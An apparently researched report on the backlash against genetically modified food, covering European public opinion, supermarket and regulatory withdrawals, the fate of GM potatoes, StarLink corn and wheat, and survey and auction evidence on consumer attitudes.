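Bonny collected the objections that came up repeatedly in French articles and debates. Critics said that the added proteins might cause allergies or slow damage to health, that companies had tested them too little, and that anyone who ate a Bt plant was eating an insecticide. They also warned that pollen could carry the new genes to wild relatives and create weeds that were hard to kill, or to a neighbour's field and spoil a harvest meant for non-GM buyers. They feared that insects would become resistant to Bt, which has other uses in farming.

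Other objections were about power. Critics said that patents and yearly seed purchases would make farmers dependent on a few multinational companies, and that poor countries would struggle to get the technology. They also said that nobody had asked for these crops, that the crops existed for the profit of the firms selling them, and that mixing them with conventional harvests had taken away shoppers' right to refuse them.

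Campaigners often talked about the environment, but Gaskell's survey data suggest that the wider public was more concerned about eating GM food. In 1999 Europeans were on average neutral about GM crops but opposed to GM food, a difference he attributes to food scares and a lack of choice. He also found that people accepted risk where they saw a benefit, as with medicines made by genetically modified bacteria, and he calls usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the first GM foods.

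Unease about tampering with nature was also widespread, even among supporters of GM food. Half of them agreed that it threatened the natural order, as did 90 percent of opponents.

In a 2001 survey that Bonny reports, 95 percent of people in the EU wanted the right to choose when it came to GM food, and 71 percent said they did not want it at all. In 1999, 38 percent of respondents disagreed that the biotechnology industry was doing a good job for society, while 30 percent agreed. In France, 51 percent disagreed and 25 percent agreed.

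### The Pusztai affair and the evidence on safety

The most famous evidence for the health objection came from Arpad Pusztai, a protein scientist at the Rowett Institute in Aberdeen. He was studying potatoes with an added snowdrop gene that made them produce a lectin, a protein poisonous to some insects. His team fed some rats the altered potatoes, others ordinary potatoes, and others ordinary potatoes mixed with the lectin. If only the rats in the first group were harmed, the cause would seem to be the genetic alteration and not the lectin.

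In August 1998, Pusztai discussed the results on British television before he had finished the work or other scientists had reviewed it. He said that the rats had stunted growth and weakened immune systems, and that he would not eat the potatoes himself. The institute at first supported him, then suspended him, stopped him from speaking publicly and did not renew his contract. Its early press releases named the wrong lectin, one toxic to mammals, which led a government minister to dismiss the findings as the predictable effect of a known poison.

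An internal audit that October concluded that the data did not support Pusztai's claims. In February 1999 a group of 22 scientists publicly disagreed with the audit. In June the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged that the experiments had used too few rats, unsuitable statistics and diets of uncertain composition. The uncertainty about the diets was particularly damaging because ordinary differences between the potatoes could have caused a difference between the rats. By Pusztai's own account, starch and sugar content varied by up to 20 percent among the potato lines. He replied that the reviewers had seen only internal reports, which did not describe his methods in full.

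*The Lancet* published some of the data in October 1999. The paper reported a thicker stomach lining in rats that ate the altered potatoes, but not stunted growth or weakened immunity, the two claims that had alarmed television viewers. The potatoes were an experimental line that nobody intended to sell as food.

Broader reviews of GM food were reassuring, then and later. In January 1999 a House of Lords committee concluded that the benefits of GM crops outweighed the risks. Campaigners called the report biased because nine of the twelve peers on the committee were farmers or had interests in the food industry (FWi, *Lords’ GM food report ‘biased’*, 1999). One owned shares in Zeneca. Even if the committee had the science right, it was poorly placed to persuade people who already suspected officials of protecting business.

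The evidence that GM food is safe is much stronger now than it was in the late 1990s. A panel of the European Food Safety Authority reviewed feeding trials in rodents and found no biologically relevant differences between animals that ate GM food and those that did not. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. It compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM ingredients for two decades, with those in western Europe, where people had eaten few, and found no pattern that pointed to GM food. The committee did find that weeds resistant to glyphosate had become a major problem for farmers, so some worries about farming proved better founded than those about eating GM food. Critics in 1999 had only about three years of experience with the crops, and a safety review could not answer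 their complaints about patents, corporate control or the lack of choice.

### How far opinion moved

The best measure of the change comes from the Eurobarometer, a survey that the European Commission runs in every member state. In 1996 and again in November 1999, researchers asked people whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. The 1999 sample was about 16,000 people across the EU. Gaskell counts people as opponents if they found GM food risky and answered no to the other three questions. The table gives figures for some of the countries that Mohorčich lists.

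| Country | Opponents in 1996 | Opponents in 1999 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% | +30 |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% | +26 |
| Italy | 39% | 51% | +12 |
| Belgium | 28% | 53% | +25 |
| Britain | 33% | 53% | +20 |
| France | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | +7 |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% | +3 |
| Austria | 69% | 70% | +1 |

Some histories give 51 percent for Britain in 1999, but Gaskell's own table has 53.

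Gaskell calculated these percentages only for what he calls the "decided public", the people who answered all four questions and whose answers fitted one of the three common patterns: outright support, support despite some risk, or opposition. Across the EU, opponents rose from 39 to 53 percent of the decided public, but only from 20 to 24 percent of everyone interviewed. Among everyone interviewed, the two kinds of supporter together fell from 32 to 21 percent, and people outside the decided public rose from 48 to 55 percent.

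Support fell by more than firm opposition grew. Most Europeans with a settled view had become opponents by 1999, but the usual summary wrongly extends this to all Europeans. Many people without a settled view had mixed feelings, and simpler questions, such as one in 2001 about not wanting genetically modified food, drew far more negative answers.

The second survey came after most of the events it might help explain, including the supermarkets' decisions and the halt to approvals. Because the series has no survey between 1996 and 1999, it cannot show whether opinion changed before the supermarkets acted or partly because they did.

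### Whether the amount or the tone of press coverage mattered

In February 1999 GM food dominated the British news for more than a week. The *Guardian* published the 22 scientists' letter on 12 February, and the argument quickly spread from Pusztai's rats to labelling, organic farming, multinational companies and whether ministers were impartial. Durant and Lindsey collected every article on the subject from eleven national newspapers between January and June.

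*Science in the Media*, a summary by Parliament's science office (POST), reports that newspapers that campaigned against GM food printed about as much on it as those that did not. But the campaigning papers took up the story earlier, ran more dramatic headlines and gave more of their space to commentary. On the two days when the story broke, science correspondents wrote none of the news articles in the sample, while political journalists wrote 45 percent of them. About one article in eight over the whole period mentioned BSE.

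George Gaskell and several co-workers had offered a different explanation in *Science* in 1999. According to Mohorčich and Reese, Gaskell's team found that press coverage had grown faster in Europe than in the United States between 1993 and 1996, before European attitudes worsened. European papers were not reliably more negative than American ones. The team suggested that the "sheer quantity" of coverage is decisive in disputes over technology, because more attention makes people more negative whatever the articles say.

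That evidence is thin. It comes from comparing a few newspapers in two places over a few years, and bibliographic indexes now list the article as retracted. Britain's earlier history also counts against it. According to Durant and Lindsey, British newspapers had given biotechnology relatively heavy and mostly favourable coverage for two decades before 1996, and public support had stayed relatively high throughout.

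The tone of the coverage is a more plausible cause, but the British study does not establish it. *The Great GM Food Debate* coded articles and did not interview readers, so it could not show that people who read the *Daily Mail*, which campaigned, changed their minds more than people who read the *Daily Telegraph*, which did not. The press was also responding to its readers. Durant and Lindsey list competition among newspapers as one reason for the campaigns, since several editors believed they were taking up a popular cause. British headlines also cannot explain why opposition rose even more in Greece, Luxembourg and Belgium. The coverage probably intensified a mistrust that BSE and the unlabelled soya had already created.

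### Why the supermarkets gave way

In 1998, a year before that controversy, the small British supermarket chain Iceland announced that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand food. Its chief executive was a member of Greenpeace. Other retailers followed, and by the spring of 1999 the major British chains and many on the continent had made similar promises. Gaskell writes that the British supermarkets acted less for safety reasons than to protect their competitive position.

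Rachel Schurman and William Munro explain this in *Fighting for the Future of Food* by the pressure that buyers could put on sellers at each step from seed company to supermarket. Two decades of mergers had left a few large chains dominating European food retailing, so campaigners had only a few companies to persuade, and each could change the recipes of thousands of products. In the United States, grain handlers and food processors were more concentrated than retailers, and pressure on any one retailer achieved less.

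The same chains were vulnerable because they competed fiercely, often on the perceived quality of their food, and their own-brand goods exposed them further. After BSE, a chain that customers trusted had an advantage it did not want to lose.

GM ingredients offered supermarket chains very little benefit, and food makers could still buy non-GM soya elsewhere. Brazil, a large soya exporter, was holding back from GM crops at the time, and Bonny thinks it did so more to protect its exports than because Brazilians were hostile to the crops. European food companies had also come to see Monsanto and its American rivals as arrogant, and the seed firms did little to reassure them.

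Removing GM ingredients was therefore an easy decision for a supermarket manager in 1998. It took a little money and some work with suppliers, while keeping them risked a campaign outside the shops and a rival advertising GM-free food. Once several chains had switched, the last one to hold out would attract all the attention. A manager could reasonably switch even if few customers would ever have shopped elsewhere.

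Shoppers had refused very little by then. They could not reject the soya because they mostly did not know which foods contained it. Sales of the labelled tomato paste fell in 1998 as the campaign was spreading, and retailers could reasonably take that as a warning, but it was one product in two chains. Most of the withdrawals were pre-emptive, and no one can now tell how many customers would have left a shop that kept GM ingredients and labelled them clearly.

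Customer opinion alone doesn't seem to explain why retailers dropped GM ingredients. In 1999 the Netherlands had the lowest share of opponents in the EU, at 25 percent of the decided public, yet most own-brand suppliers there removed them that year. Large food companies sold across borders, and using one recipe for several countries was simpler than matching each country's opinion.

Companies removed GM ingredients to calm their customers, but the withdrawals also gave customers a new reason to think the ingredients were dangerous. In focus groups, British consumers told Gaskell's team that the supermarkets' decisions had confirmed their suspicion that they had been eating unsafe food for years without being told.

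In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) compare the British campaign with its American counterpart. They conclude that although the two movements were similar, the British one effectively closed the country's market for GM food in the late 1990s, while the American one had a negligible impact. They attribute the difference to how each country's food industry worked, including its culture and economics. That fits the timing of the British withdrawals, but the countries differed in many other ways, and Americans had not gone through the BSE crisis.

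### How approvals stopped

Governments were acting at the same time, through a separate process. Under EU law, a company applied to one member state for permission to sell a GM crop. That country's regulator assessed the application and sent it to the other member states, any of which could object or ask for more data. If they could not agree, the decision passed to the EU level, where ministers and officials from every country had a say, so a few determined governments could delay approval.

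Campaigners concentrated on countries that were already cautious, notably Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth gave regulators there scientific papers and introduced them to scientists who thought the risks were greater than the companies admitted. One activist told Schurman and Munro that the companies' applications were "really quite sketchy", which made them easy to criticise. By 1998 the volume of requests for more information had brought the approval system to a halt.

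Some governments went further and blocked crops that the EU had already approved. Austria and Luxembourg banned an insect-resistant maize from the Swiss company Novartis, using a clause that let a country restrict an approved product it had grounds to consider a risk. Greece banned imports of a herbicide-tolerant rapeseed, and France suspended the commercial use of GM rapeseed and sugar beet for two years.

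France's change of position mattered especially because its government had supported biotechnology as recently as 1997. Protests at home made ministers hesitate, and in 1999 they pressed the EU to suspend all commercial approvals. The British government also retreated from its earlier support as the public demanded more openness about food policy. In June 1999 France, Denmark, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had enough votes to block new approvals, declared that they would do so until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients.

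Europe's de facto moratorium on approving new GM crops lasted until 2004. Accounts date its start to 1998 or 1999, depending on whether they count from the last approval or from the declaration. No law forbade new GM crops, and the Commission wanted approvals to resume.

Public opinion clearly affected some of these decisions, though its role varied by country. Austrian opinion was already hostile in 1996 and hardly changed, so Austria's ban did not depend on the swing that followed. Opinion in France and Greece did change sharply. *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'*, in The Wilson Quarterly, quotes Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister and a leading Green, as later saying that "Europeans do not want genetically modified food—period," and that it did not matter what research showed.

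Others put more weight on institutions. *Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* calls the campaigners' success a rare achievement in EU policymaking and attributes it to peculiar circumstances that let them hold off the Commission's plans for a time. The voting rules were one of those circumstances. If a simple majority of member states had been enough, the same public hostility might have delayed the plans by only months.

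Monsanto ran a $5 million advertising campaign in Europe in 1998 to win support for the crops. In October 1999 its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, spoke by video link to a Greenpeace conference in London. He said that people had understandably taken Monsanto's confidence in its technology for arrogance, and that the company had probably "irritated and antagonized" more people than it had persuaded.

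## Which crops were withdrawn and which spread, 1999 to 2004

While European supermarkets were removing GM ingredients, farmers elsewhere were rapidly planting more GM crops. The area planted worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, which Mohorčich and Reese rank among the fastest starts on record for any technology. It reached about 59 million hectares in 2002, two thirds of it in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agricultural Biotechnology in Global Markets* (2003).

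Nearly all of that growth was in soybeans, corn, cotton and rapeseed. Companies hoping to sell other GM foods did badly. In January 2001 Henry Miller, a supporter of the technology who had handled it at the US Food and Drug Administration, told Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001) of the *New York Times* that "Food biotech is dead". By 2004 seed companies had stopped selling GM potatoes, tomatoes and one type of GM corn, and had shelved a GM wheat and a GM rice before either went on sale.

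### Potatoes

Monsanto began selling its NewLeaf potato in 1995, with a Bt gene that made the plant poisonous to the Colorado potato beetle. A version launched in 1998 also resisted leafroll virus, which discolours the potato's flesh. Growers in Idaho saved about $141 an acre with the newer version, mostly on insecticide. North American plantings rose from 1,800 acres in 1995 to about 55,000 at their peak.

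In the spring of 2000 the big buyers refused NewLeaf, Monsanto's genetically modified potato. McDonald's told its french-fry suppliers to stop using it, and one of the largest, J.R. Simplot, told its farmers to stop growing it. Frito-Lay told its potato-chip growers the same. Procter & Gamble, which made Pringles, asked a North Dakota farmer who supplied its potato flakes how soon he could provide only conventional potatoes. He dropped NewLeaf that year, although it had made up a fifth of his crop. In March 2001 Monsanto confirmed that it would stop selling the seed after that spring, and by 2002 nobody was growing the potato.

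Restaurant customers had no part in the refusals, since the fries carried no label and nobody eating them could tell which came from NewLeaf potatoes. *Is China the Market for Genetically Modified Potatoes?* (Curtis, McCluskey and Wahl, 2002) attributes the refusals to fear that attitudes in Europe and Japan would lead to a consumer backlash.

In 1999 shoppers on Prince Edward Island, Canada, could choose fresh GM potatoes, which Monsanto put in grocery stores with advertising, in-store information and a free telephone line. The whole crop sold quickly, at higher prices than ordinary potatoes. This is weak evidence about shoppers elsewhere, because the sale was small and heavily promoted, and islanders had a local reason to want less spraying, since pesticides washing off potato fields had killed fish. McCain, the world's largest maker of frozen fries and a major buyer of the island's potatoes,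 then announced that it would stop taking GM potatoes because it expected consumers to resist them.

The main rival explanation for NewLeaf's withdrawal is farmers' lack of interest. Kilman (2001) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Monsanto's Genetically Modified Potatoes Find Slim Market, Despite Repelling Bugs* that NewLeaf never took more than 5 percent of the seed market. Potato prices were low, and many growers would not pay extra for the seed. Monsanto said it was dropping the potato to concentrate on the much larger markets for oilseeds, cotton, corn and wheat. According to trade figures, plantings slipped to 45,000 acres in 1999, before McDonald's acted, although Kilman dates the peak to that year.

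Slow sales probably made the potato easier to give up, but plantings had grown thirtyfold in a few years before falling by about half in the season when the buyers refused the crop. The refusal also outlasted the low prices. More than a decade later, processors still asked an Idaho grower for a certificate that his fields were free of the NewLeaf gene, according to PotatoPro's *Idaho growers eye BASF's new GM potato*. McDonald's also turned down Simplot's own GM potato, Fortune (2016) reported.

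### A restaurant chain's sums

A saving of $141 an acre matters to a farmer, but an acre of Idaho potatoes makes roughly 70,000 portions of fries. Even if growers had passed on the whole saving, it would have come to about a fifth of a cent a portion.

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the saving of a fifth of a cent per portion. Suppose a chain sells a billion portions a year, so that GM potatoes save it $2 million. Its managers think there is a 2 percent chance each year that campaigners will single the chain out, which would cost it $300 million in lost sales and extra advertising. The expected cost is $6 million a year, so the managers should refuse the potatoes even though they think a campaign is unlikely. GM potatoes would be worth using only if the risk were below about 0.7 percent.

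Now suppose the chain also fries in GM soya oil, and a guaranteed non-GM supply would cost an extra cent a portion, or $10 million a year. If a campaign over the oil would be as likely and as damaging as in the first case, avoiding it is worth only $6 million, so the chain keeps the oil. Its customers have the same opinions in both cases, and only the cost of the substitute differs.

Actual costs followed the same pattern. Most American potatoes were conventional in 2000, so a chain could easily avoid GM ones. Soybeans were harder to avoid because half the crop was GM and soy went into far more ingredients. No chain published a calculation of this kind, and McDonald's would not discuss its potato policy.

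### StarLink and the taco shells

StarLink was a Bt corn from the French company Aventis CropScience. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency licensed it for animal feed and industrial uses but not for human food, because its insecticidal protein might cause allergies. The licence could work only if farmers and grain handlers kept StarLink apart from other corn, but some growers later said that nobody had told them to.

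On 18 September 2000 the *Washington Post* reported that a laboratory working for campaigners had found traces of StarLink in taco shells made by Kraft. Kraft recalled the shells, and the recalls spread to nearly 300 products, including more than 80 kinds of taco shell. Lin, Price and Allen, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, note in *StarLink* (2002) that many of these recalls were precautions, and that the companies had not necessarily found StarLink in the food.

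Aventis gave up its licence for StarLink corn in autumn 2000 and paid farmers a premium of 25 cents a bushel to keep the corn out of food. StarLink had covered less than 1 percent of American corn land, but Aventis estimated that more than 430 million bushels from two harvests had been mixed with it. About two thirds of the feed-corn shipments bound for Japan between April and September 2000 tested positive for StarLink. US government scientists later tested blood from people who had reported allergic reactions and found no sign that the protein in StarLink had caused them.

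Food makers and Japanese importers would accept no StarLink corn, and the grain trade could not reliably meet that standard. Inspectors calculated that a cargo with one StarLink kernel in a thousand still had more than a 9 percent chance of passing the approved test. A shipment of food corn to Japan tested positive for StarLink as late as December 2002.

Carter and Smith (2006), in *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare*, measured how much StarLink lowered prices across the whole corn market. They used the price of sorghum, another feed grain whose price normally moves with corn's, to predict what corn would have cost without StarLink. The actual price was about 7 percent lower than predicted for at least a year. On a crop worth some $17 billion a year, that is a loss of more than $1 billion, although government support payments made up part of it for farmers.

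Carter and Smith found that the fall began in July, two months before the newspaper story, and they infer that the trade already knew about the contamination. But something else may have lowered the price of corn that summer, and it is hard to separate the causes by comparing two prices.

Lin and colleagues found smaller effects. At first, corn mixed with StarLink generally sold for 7 to 12 cents a bushel (4 to 6 percent of the average price) less than clean corn, but the gap had nearly disappeared by 2002. Lin and colleagues attribute most of the fall in exports to Japan and South Korea to competition from South Africa, China, Argentina and Brazil. Their price figures compare mixed corn with clean corn, whereas Carter and Smith estimated the fall in the price of all American corn, so the results do not directly conflict.

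The corn was withdrawn because it was not licensed as food, and Aventis and the grain trade had failed to keep it out of food. Shoppers' dislike of GM food did not cause the withdrawal.

### Wheat, rice and the fear of losing exports

Wheat was one of the four crops Monsanto had chosen over potatoes. Its Roundup Ready spring wheat tolerated glyphosate, and the company said that six years of field tests showed potential yield gains of 5 to 15 percent. Many of the farmers Monsanto hoped would buy the wheat did not want it. In 2001 farmers in North Dakota and Montana backed bills for a moratorium. Olson's chapter on the dispute describes further bills in 2003 that would have made seed companies strictly liable for contamination.

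These farmers were worried about their foreign customers. Wisner (2003), in *Market Risks of Genetically Modified Wheat*, explains why wheat was more likely than corn or soybeans to lose foreign buyers. People eat most spring wheat as flour, which keeps the GM protein that refining removes from oil and syrup, so GM wheat would fall under the food labelling laws that at least 37 countries had by then. American farmers exported about 40 percent of their spring wheat, against 18 percent of their corn. They grew only 8 percent of the world's wheat, so foreign millers could easily buy elsewhere.

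Wisner, an economist at Iowa State University, concluded that introducing GM spring wheat could cut US spring wheat exports by 30 to 50 percent and the price by about a third. Wheat that bakers will not buy has to be sold as animal feed, for about a third less. Monsanto officials called his conclusion more speculation than fact (Kolpack, 2003, *Report says biotech wheat could cut exports in half*). Wisner did the study for the Western Organization of Resource Councils, a farm group, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Study* (2003). Nobody had sold any GM wheat, so he inferred the losses from consumer surveys, the experience with other crops and what millers said they would do.

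Britain's largest miller said it would not buy GM wheat while consumers opposed it. The Canadian Wheat Board (2004), which sold the Prairie farmers' crop abroad, reported that the buyers of 87 percent of the previous year's spring wheat had said they would refuse GM wheat. These buyers lost nothing by saying so while other countries offered non-GM wheat, and some might have accepted GM wheat at a discount. But growers had seen other crops lose European buyers and had reason to believe the threat.

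Monsanto (2004) announced on 10 May that it was deferring its genetically modified wheat. It said the area planted with spring wheat had fallen by nearly a quarter since 1997, that the trait would help only some growers, and that the industry was not united behind it. The statement did not mention consumers, but Greenpeace's *Monsanto Drops Genetically Engineered Wheat* (2004) claimed a victory for them.

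Weak demand from farmers played some part. The director of North Dakota's agricultural experiment station told The New York Times (2004) that growers would probably rather have wheat that resisted drought or fusarium, a fungus that produces toxins. Regulation may also have contributed. Berwald, Carter and Gruère (2006), in *Rejecting New Technology*, argue that Canada's strict rules on new wheat varieties acted as a veto. The United States had almost no such rules, but Monsanto had promised to release its genetically modified wheat in both countries at once or not at all. The promise was most likely meant to keep growers in either country from losing customers to the other. If so, the Canadian rules mattered in the United States largely because of the fear of losing exports.

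Monsanto had already pulled back in Europe, announcing in October 2003 that it would leave the European cereal-seed business and close its wheat-breeding centre in Cambridge, England. The centre bred conventional and hybrid varieties, and the company presented the closure as a commercial decision, so the backlash may not have been the main cause. But a company selling GM traits buys plant breeders partly for their local varieties, to which it can add those traits, and by then the EU had approved no new GM crop for five years.

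Rice attracted less attention. Aventis had a weedkiller-tolerant rice that American regulators had cleared by 2000, but it never sold the seed. People eat rice as a whole grain, and American growers export close to half of it, so the wheat growers' reasoning probably applied to rice too. Han and Garcia (2015) cite a study that found a significant but brief fall in the American rice market after a later contamination with GM rice.

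### What Europe's closed market cost

American corn exporters had by then lost most of their European sales. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *International Trade* (2001) that these sales had fallen from an average of about $300 million a year in the mid-1990s to less than $10 million. American farmers were growing some GM varieties that the EU had not approved, and traces of them could turn up in any shipment, so exporters largely stopped sending corn to Europe.

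Europeans disliked GM soybeans as much as GM corn, and both crops went mainly into animal feed. But GAO found that soybean exports had not been disrupted by 2001, because American farmers grew only one GM variety and the EU had approved it before approvals stopped. Regulatory approval therefore explains the loss of the corn trade better than public opinion does. To protect their sales, American soybean producers held back new varieties that the EU had not approved, and Argentine farmers put off planting Roundup Ready corn for the same reason.

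A US trade adviser quoted by Dow Jones (1999) said exporters were losing $200 million a year in corn sales to Spain and Portugal. When the United States took the dispute to the World Trade Organization in 2003, an industry spokeswoman told The Scientist that the moratorium had cost farmers more than $1 billion in grain exports. Both had reason to give a high figure, but five years of losses at GAO's rate would come to roughly $1 billion.

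The loss of European sales was minor for American corn as a whole. Total exports fell by 19 million tonnes between 1995 and 1998, and Europe accounted for only about 3 million of that. The largest part of the decline was in East Asia, where China had switched from importing corn to exporting it.

Canada's rapeseed growers lost more. Their seed exports to the EU peaked at $425 million in 1994 and had fallen to zero by 1999, according to *Genetically Modified Food Debate* (Maclean's, 1999). Because 1994 was the best year and came before GM varieties were widespread, the comparison may exaggerate the effect. Canadian farmers kept planting GM rapeseed, which made up 60 to 70 percent of the 1999 crop. They were already using the seed and still had buyers in Japan, Mexico and the United States.

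### Why soybeans, corn and cotton kept spreading

By 2000 American farmers were planting GM seed on 54 percent of their soybean acres, 61 percent of their cotton acres and 25 percent of their corn acres. All three crops had large uses where buyers had little reason to care whether the crop was genetically modified. Farm animals ate about 60 percent of the American corn crop, and distillers turned some of the rest into fuel. Textile mills bought the cotton for its fibre.

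Refining helped too. Wet milling, which produces corn syrup, starch and oil, leaves the added protein in the by-products used as animal feed. Dry milling, which makes the flour for taco shells, leaves the protein in the flour, so StarLink was a much bigger problem for taco shells than for soft drinks sweetened with corn syrup.

Some companies refused GM corn for foods that people recognise as corn or choose with particular care. In 1999 the baby-food makers Gerber and Heinz said they would stop using GM corn and soybeans, although Gerber's parent company, Novartis, sold GM corn seed. The following winter, Frito-Lay told the farmers who supplied corn for its snacks not to plant GM varieties. These companies bought a small share of the harvest and could arrange a separate supply. Farmers who wanted to keep growing GM corn could sell it for feed.

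Timing, which Paarlberg stresses, may matter as much as how a crop is used. By 2000 many American farmers were accustomed to GM soybeans, but few had tried the GM potato and none had grown GM wheat commercially. However, soybeans, corn and cotton had both an early start and uses that shoppers could not see, so these cases cannot show which mattered more.

A GM papaya that Americans ate fresh did succeed. Hawaiian growers adopted the virus-resistant fruit from 1998 because ringspot virus was destroying their orchards and they had no good substitute. McDonald's, by contrast, could easily buy non-GM potatoes.

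| Crop | Trait | Who gained | Who could refuse | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | Resisted beetles, later also a virus | Growers | A few restaurant chains and processors | Off the market after 2001 | Buyers' fear of a campaign, helped by modest seed sales |
| StarLink corn | Killed insects | Growers | Regulators, food makers, Japanese importers | Off the market in 2000 | No licence for food and failed segregation |
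| Spring wheat | Survived glyphosate | Some growers | Foreign millers and the growers themselves | Shelved in 2004, never sold | Fear of losing exports |
| Rice | Survived a weedkiller | Growers | Millers and importers | Never sold | Probably fear of losing exports |
| Fresh tomato (Flavr Savr) | Softened more slowly | Shoppers, in theory | Shoppers | Production ended in 1997 | Production cost |
| Tomato paste | Firmer fruit | Processors, and shoppers through a lower price | Shoppers and two British supermarkets | Off the shelves in 1999 | Supermarkets' withdrawal as sales fell |
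| Soybeans | Survived glyphosate | Growers | Feed and oil buyers | Spread | Hidden uses and EU approval |
| Other corn | Killed insects or survived a weedkiller | Growers | Feed, fuel and syrup makers, EU regulators | Spread, but lost the EU market | Large domestic demand for feed |
| Cotton | Killed insects or survived a weedkiller | Growers | Textile mills | Spread | Sold mainly as fibre |

Among the failed crops, shoppers could knowingly refuse only the two tomato products and the potatoes on Prince Edward Island. All three found willing buyers, at least at first. The later fall in sales of the tomato paste is the closest these cases come to shoppers rejecting a GM food they could recognise.

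## What shoppers said and what they paid, in surveys and experiments

Few people ever had the chance to reject a labelled GM food in a shop, so most of the evidence about individual consumers comes from surveys and from laboratory experiments in which researchers sold people food and recorded what they paid. People expressed far more hostility in the surveys than they showed when bidding.

### Opposition whatever the benefits

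An American survey from the summer of 2013 is the usual evidence that people reject GM food on principle. Scott et al. (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, analysed answers from 859 adults, a sample that resembled the US population in age, sex and income. Respondents were asked whether they agreed with several statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. The 64 percent who disagreed with "I do not oppose this" counted as opponents. Of these, 71 percent, or 46 percent of the whole sample, also agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

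Psychologists call a value sacred or protected when people say they would not trade it for anything, least of all money. Many people object to the sale of human organs in this way, even if a market would leave people better off on average. When people object to genetically modified crops in this way, evidence about yields or safety does little to change their minds, because their objection was not based on it.

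Scott et al. connect the objection with disgust. They asked people to imagine, for example, a woman eating a tomato with added genes that kept it fresh, and to rate their disgust from 1 to 9. Those who wanted a ban whatever the benefits averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. The survey also asked about fishing that kills dolphins. Most people wanted that banned whatever the benefits, but anger, not disgust, distinguished the absolute opponents from the milder ones.

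In three of the four food stories, readers felt more disgust when the eater did not know the food was GM. The psychologists had not predicted this, and they suspect readers were reacting to deception by the seller. That would fit the anger in Europe over unlabelled soybeans.

In a pilot study, 355 online workers rated ten arguments for GM food, including its potential to prevent blindness and hunger in poor countries. Some rated the arguments before answering the questions about a ban, and the rest afterwards. Absolute opposition was 29 percent among those who saw the arguments first and 35 percent among the others. The groups were small, so this difference could easily be chance, but the result is also consistent with a true fall of 15 points. The pilot shows little more than that a short list of benefits does not transform opinion.

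The same psychologists, Inbar, Scott and Rozin, later surveyed 1,599 people in France, Germany and the United States for *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*. They found that 93 percent of French opponents of the technology and 87 percent of German ones wanted a ban regardless of the consequences. Their 2019 conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, reported that this opposition did respond to arguments that answered the moral objections.

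Other psychologists doubt that the opposition is absolute. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argue that people oppose GM food because they think it is harmful, and that perceived harm accounts for 30 times more of the variation in moral judgments than disgust does. Scott and her co-authors called that figure false. In their own analysis of support for legal restrictions, however, perceived risk has a weight of 0.55 and disgust only 0.12. They reply that disgust makes people see more risk, so the comparison understates the influence of disgust, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether the disgust or the perceived risk came first.

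The 64 percent figure also needs careful interpretation. The question covered animals as well as plants, and people tend to like GM meat least. It had no "I don't know" option, although in another American survey that year 54 percent said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. Scott et al. accept that many absolute opponents probably eat GM corn and soya regularly, knowingly or not, because so many American packaged foods contain them.

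### Beliefs about safety, and the fall in European concern

In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 37 percent of the American public said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88 percent of the members of a large American scientific association. The gap was wider than on any other subject in the survey, including climate change and evolution.

Eurobarometer surveys appear to show a steep fall in Europeans' concern about GM food between 2005 and 2019, but the two surveys asked different questions. In 2005, interviewers went through a list of possible food risks and asked how worried people were about each, and 62 percent said they were worried about GM ingredients in food and drink. In 2019, interviewers asked people to choose, from the topics they had heard of, up to five that concerned them most, and 27 percent chose GM ingredients. Someone moderately worried about GM food,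 but more worried about five other topics, such as pesticides, antibiotics and additives, could count as concerned in 2005 and not in 2019.

Some of the fall may still be real, because campaigns had quietened and most Europeans no longer came across GM food. But the 2019 figure is stronger evidence that GM food ranked below other worries than that people had come to accept it. The low ranking was not new. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, CONSUMERCHOICE, an EU-funded study of shoppers in ten countries in the years after 2004, found that GM food was not the main thing on people's minds when they talked about buying food.

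### How an experimental auction works

People answering a survey don't have to spend money on the foods they say they prefer, so economists have also tested attitudes by selling people food. They use auctions in which bidders do best by offering exactly what the item is worth to them.

In the classic auction design, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to offer what the item is worth to them. Suppose a bag of tortilla chips is worth $1.00 to a bidder. If she offers 70 cents and someone else offers 80, she misses a bag she could have had for 80 cents. If she offers $1.30 and someone else offers $1.20, she pays $1.20 for something worth $1.00 to her. By having people bid on the same food with and without a GM label, researchers can measure how much the label changes what they will pay.

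A bidder who expects to be outbid has no reason to think hard about her offer, and the people who most dislike GM food are likely to be in that position. Huffman, Shogren and colleagues (2003), in *Consumer Willingness to Pay for Genetically Modified Food Labels*, dealt with this problem by making the number of winners random. They ranked all the bids and drew a number between two and the number of bidders. If they drew four, the three highest bidders each bought one item at the fourth-highest bid. Even a low bidder might then have to buy, so a careless offer could cost her money.

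### What French and American bidders did

The best-known auctions took place in Grenoble, France. Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux recruited a sample chosen to match the French population for *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?* (2004). Times Higher Education's *Are European consumers really bothered about GM foods?* (2002) reported that 37 organisations, ranging from Monsanto to Greenpeace, supported the team's research. Participants tasted several similar products and bid on them without knowing which contained GM ingredients. The researchers then revealed more about each product in stages and took new bids.

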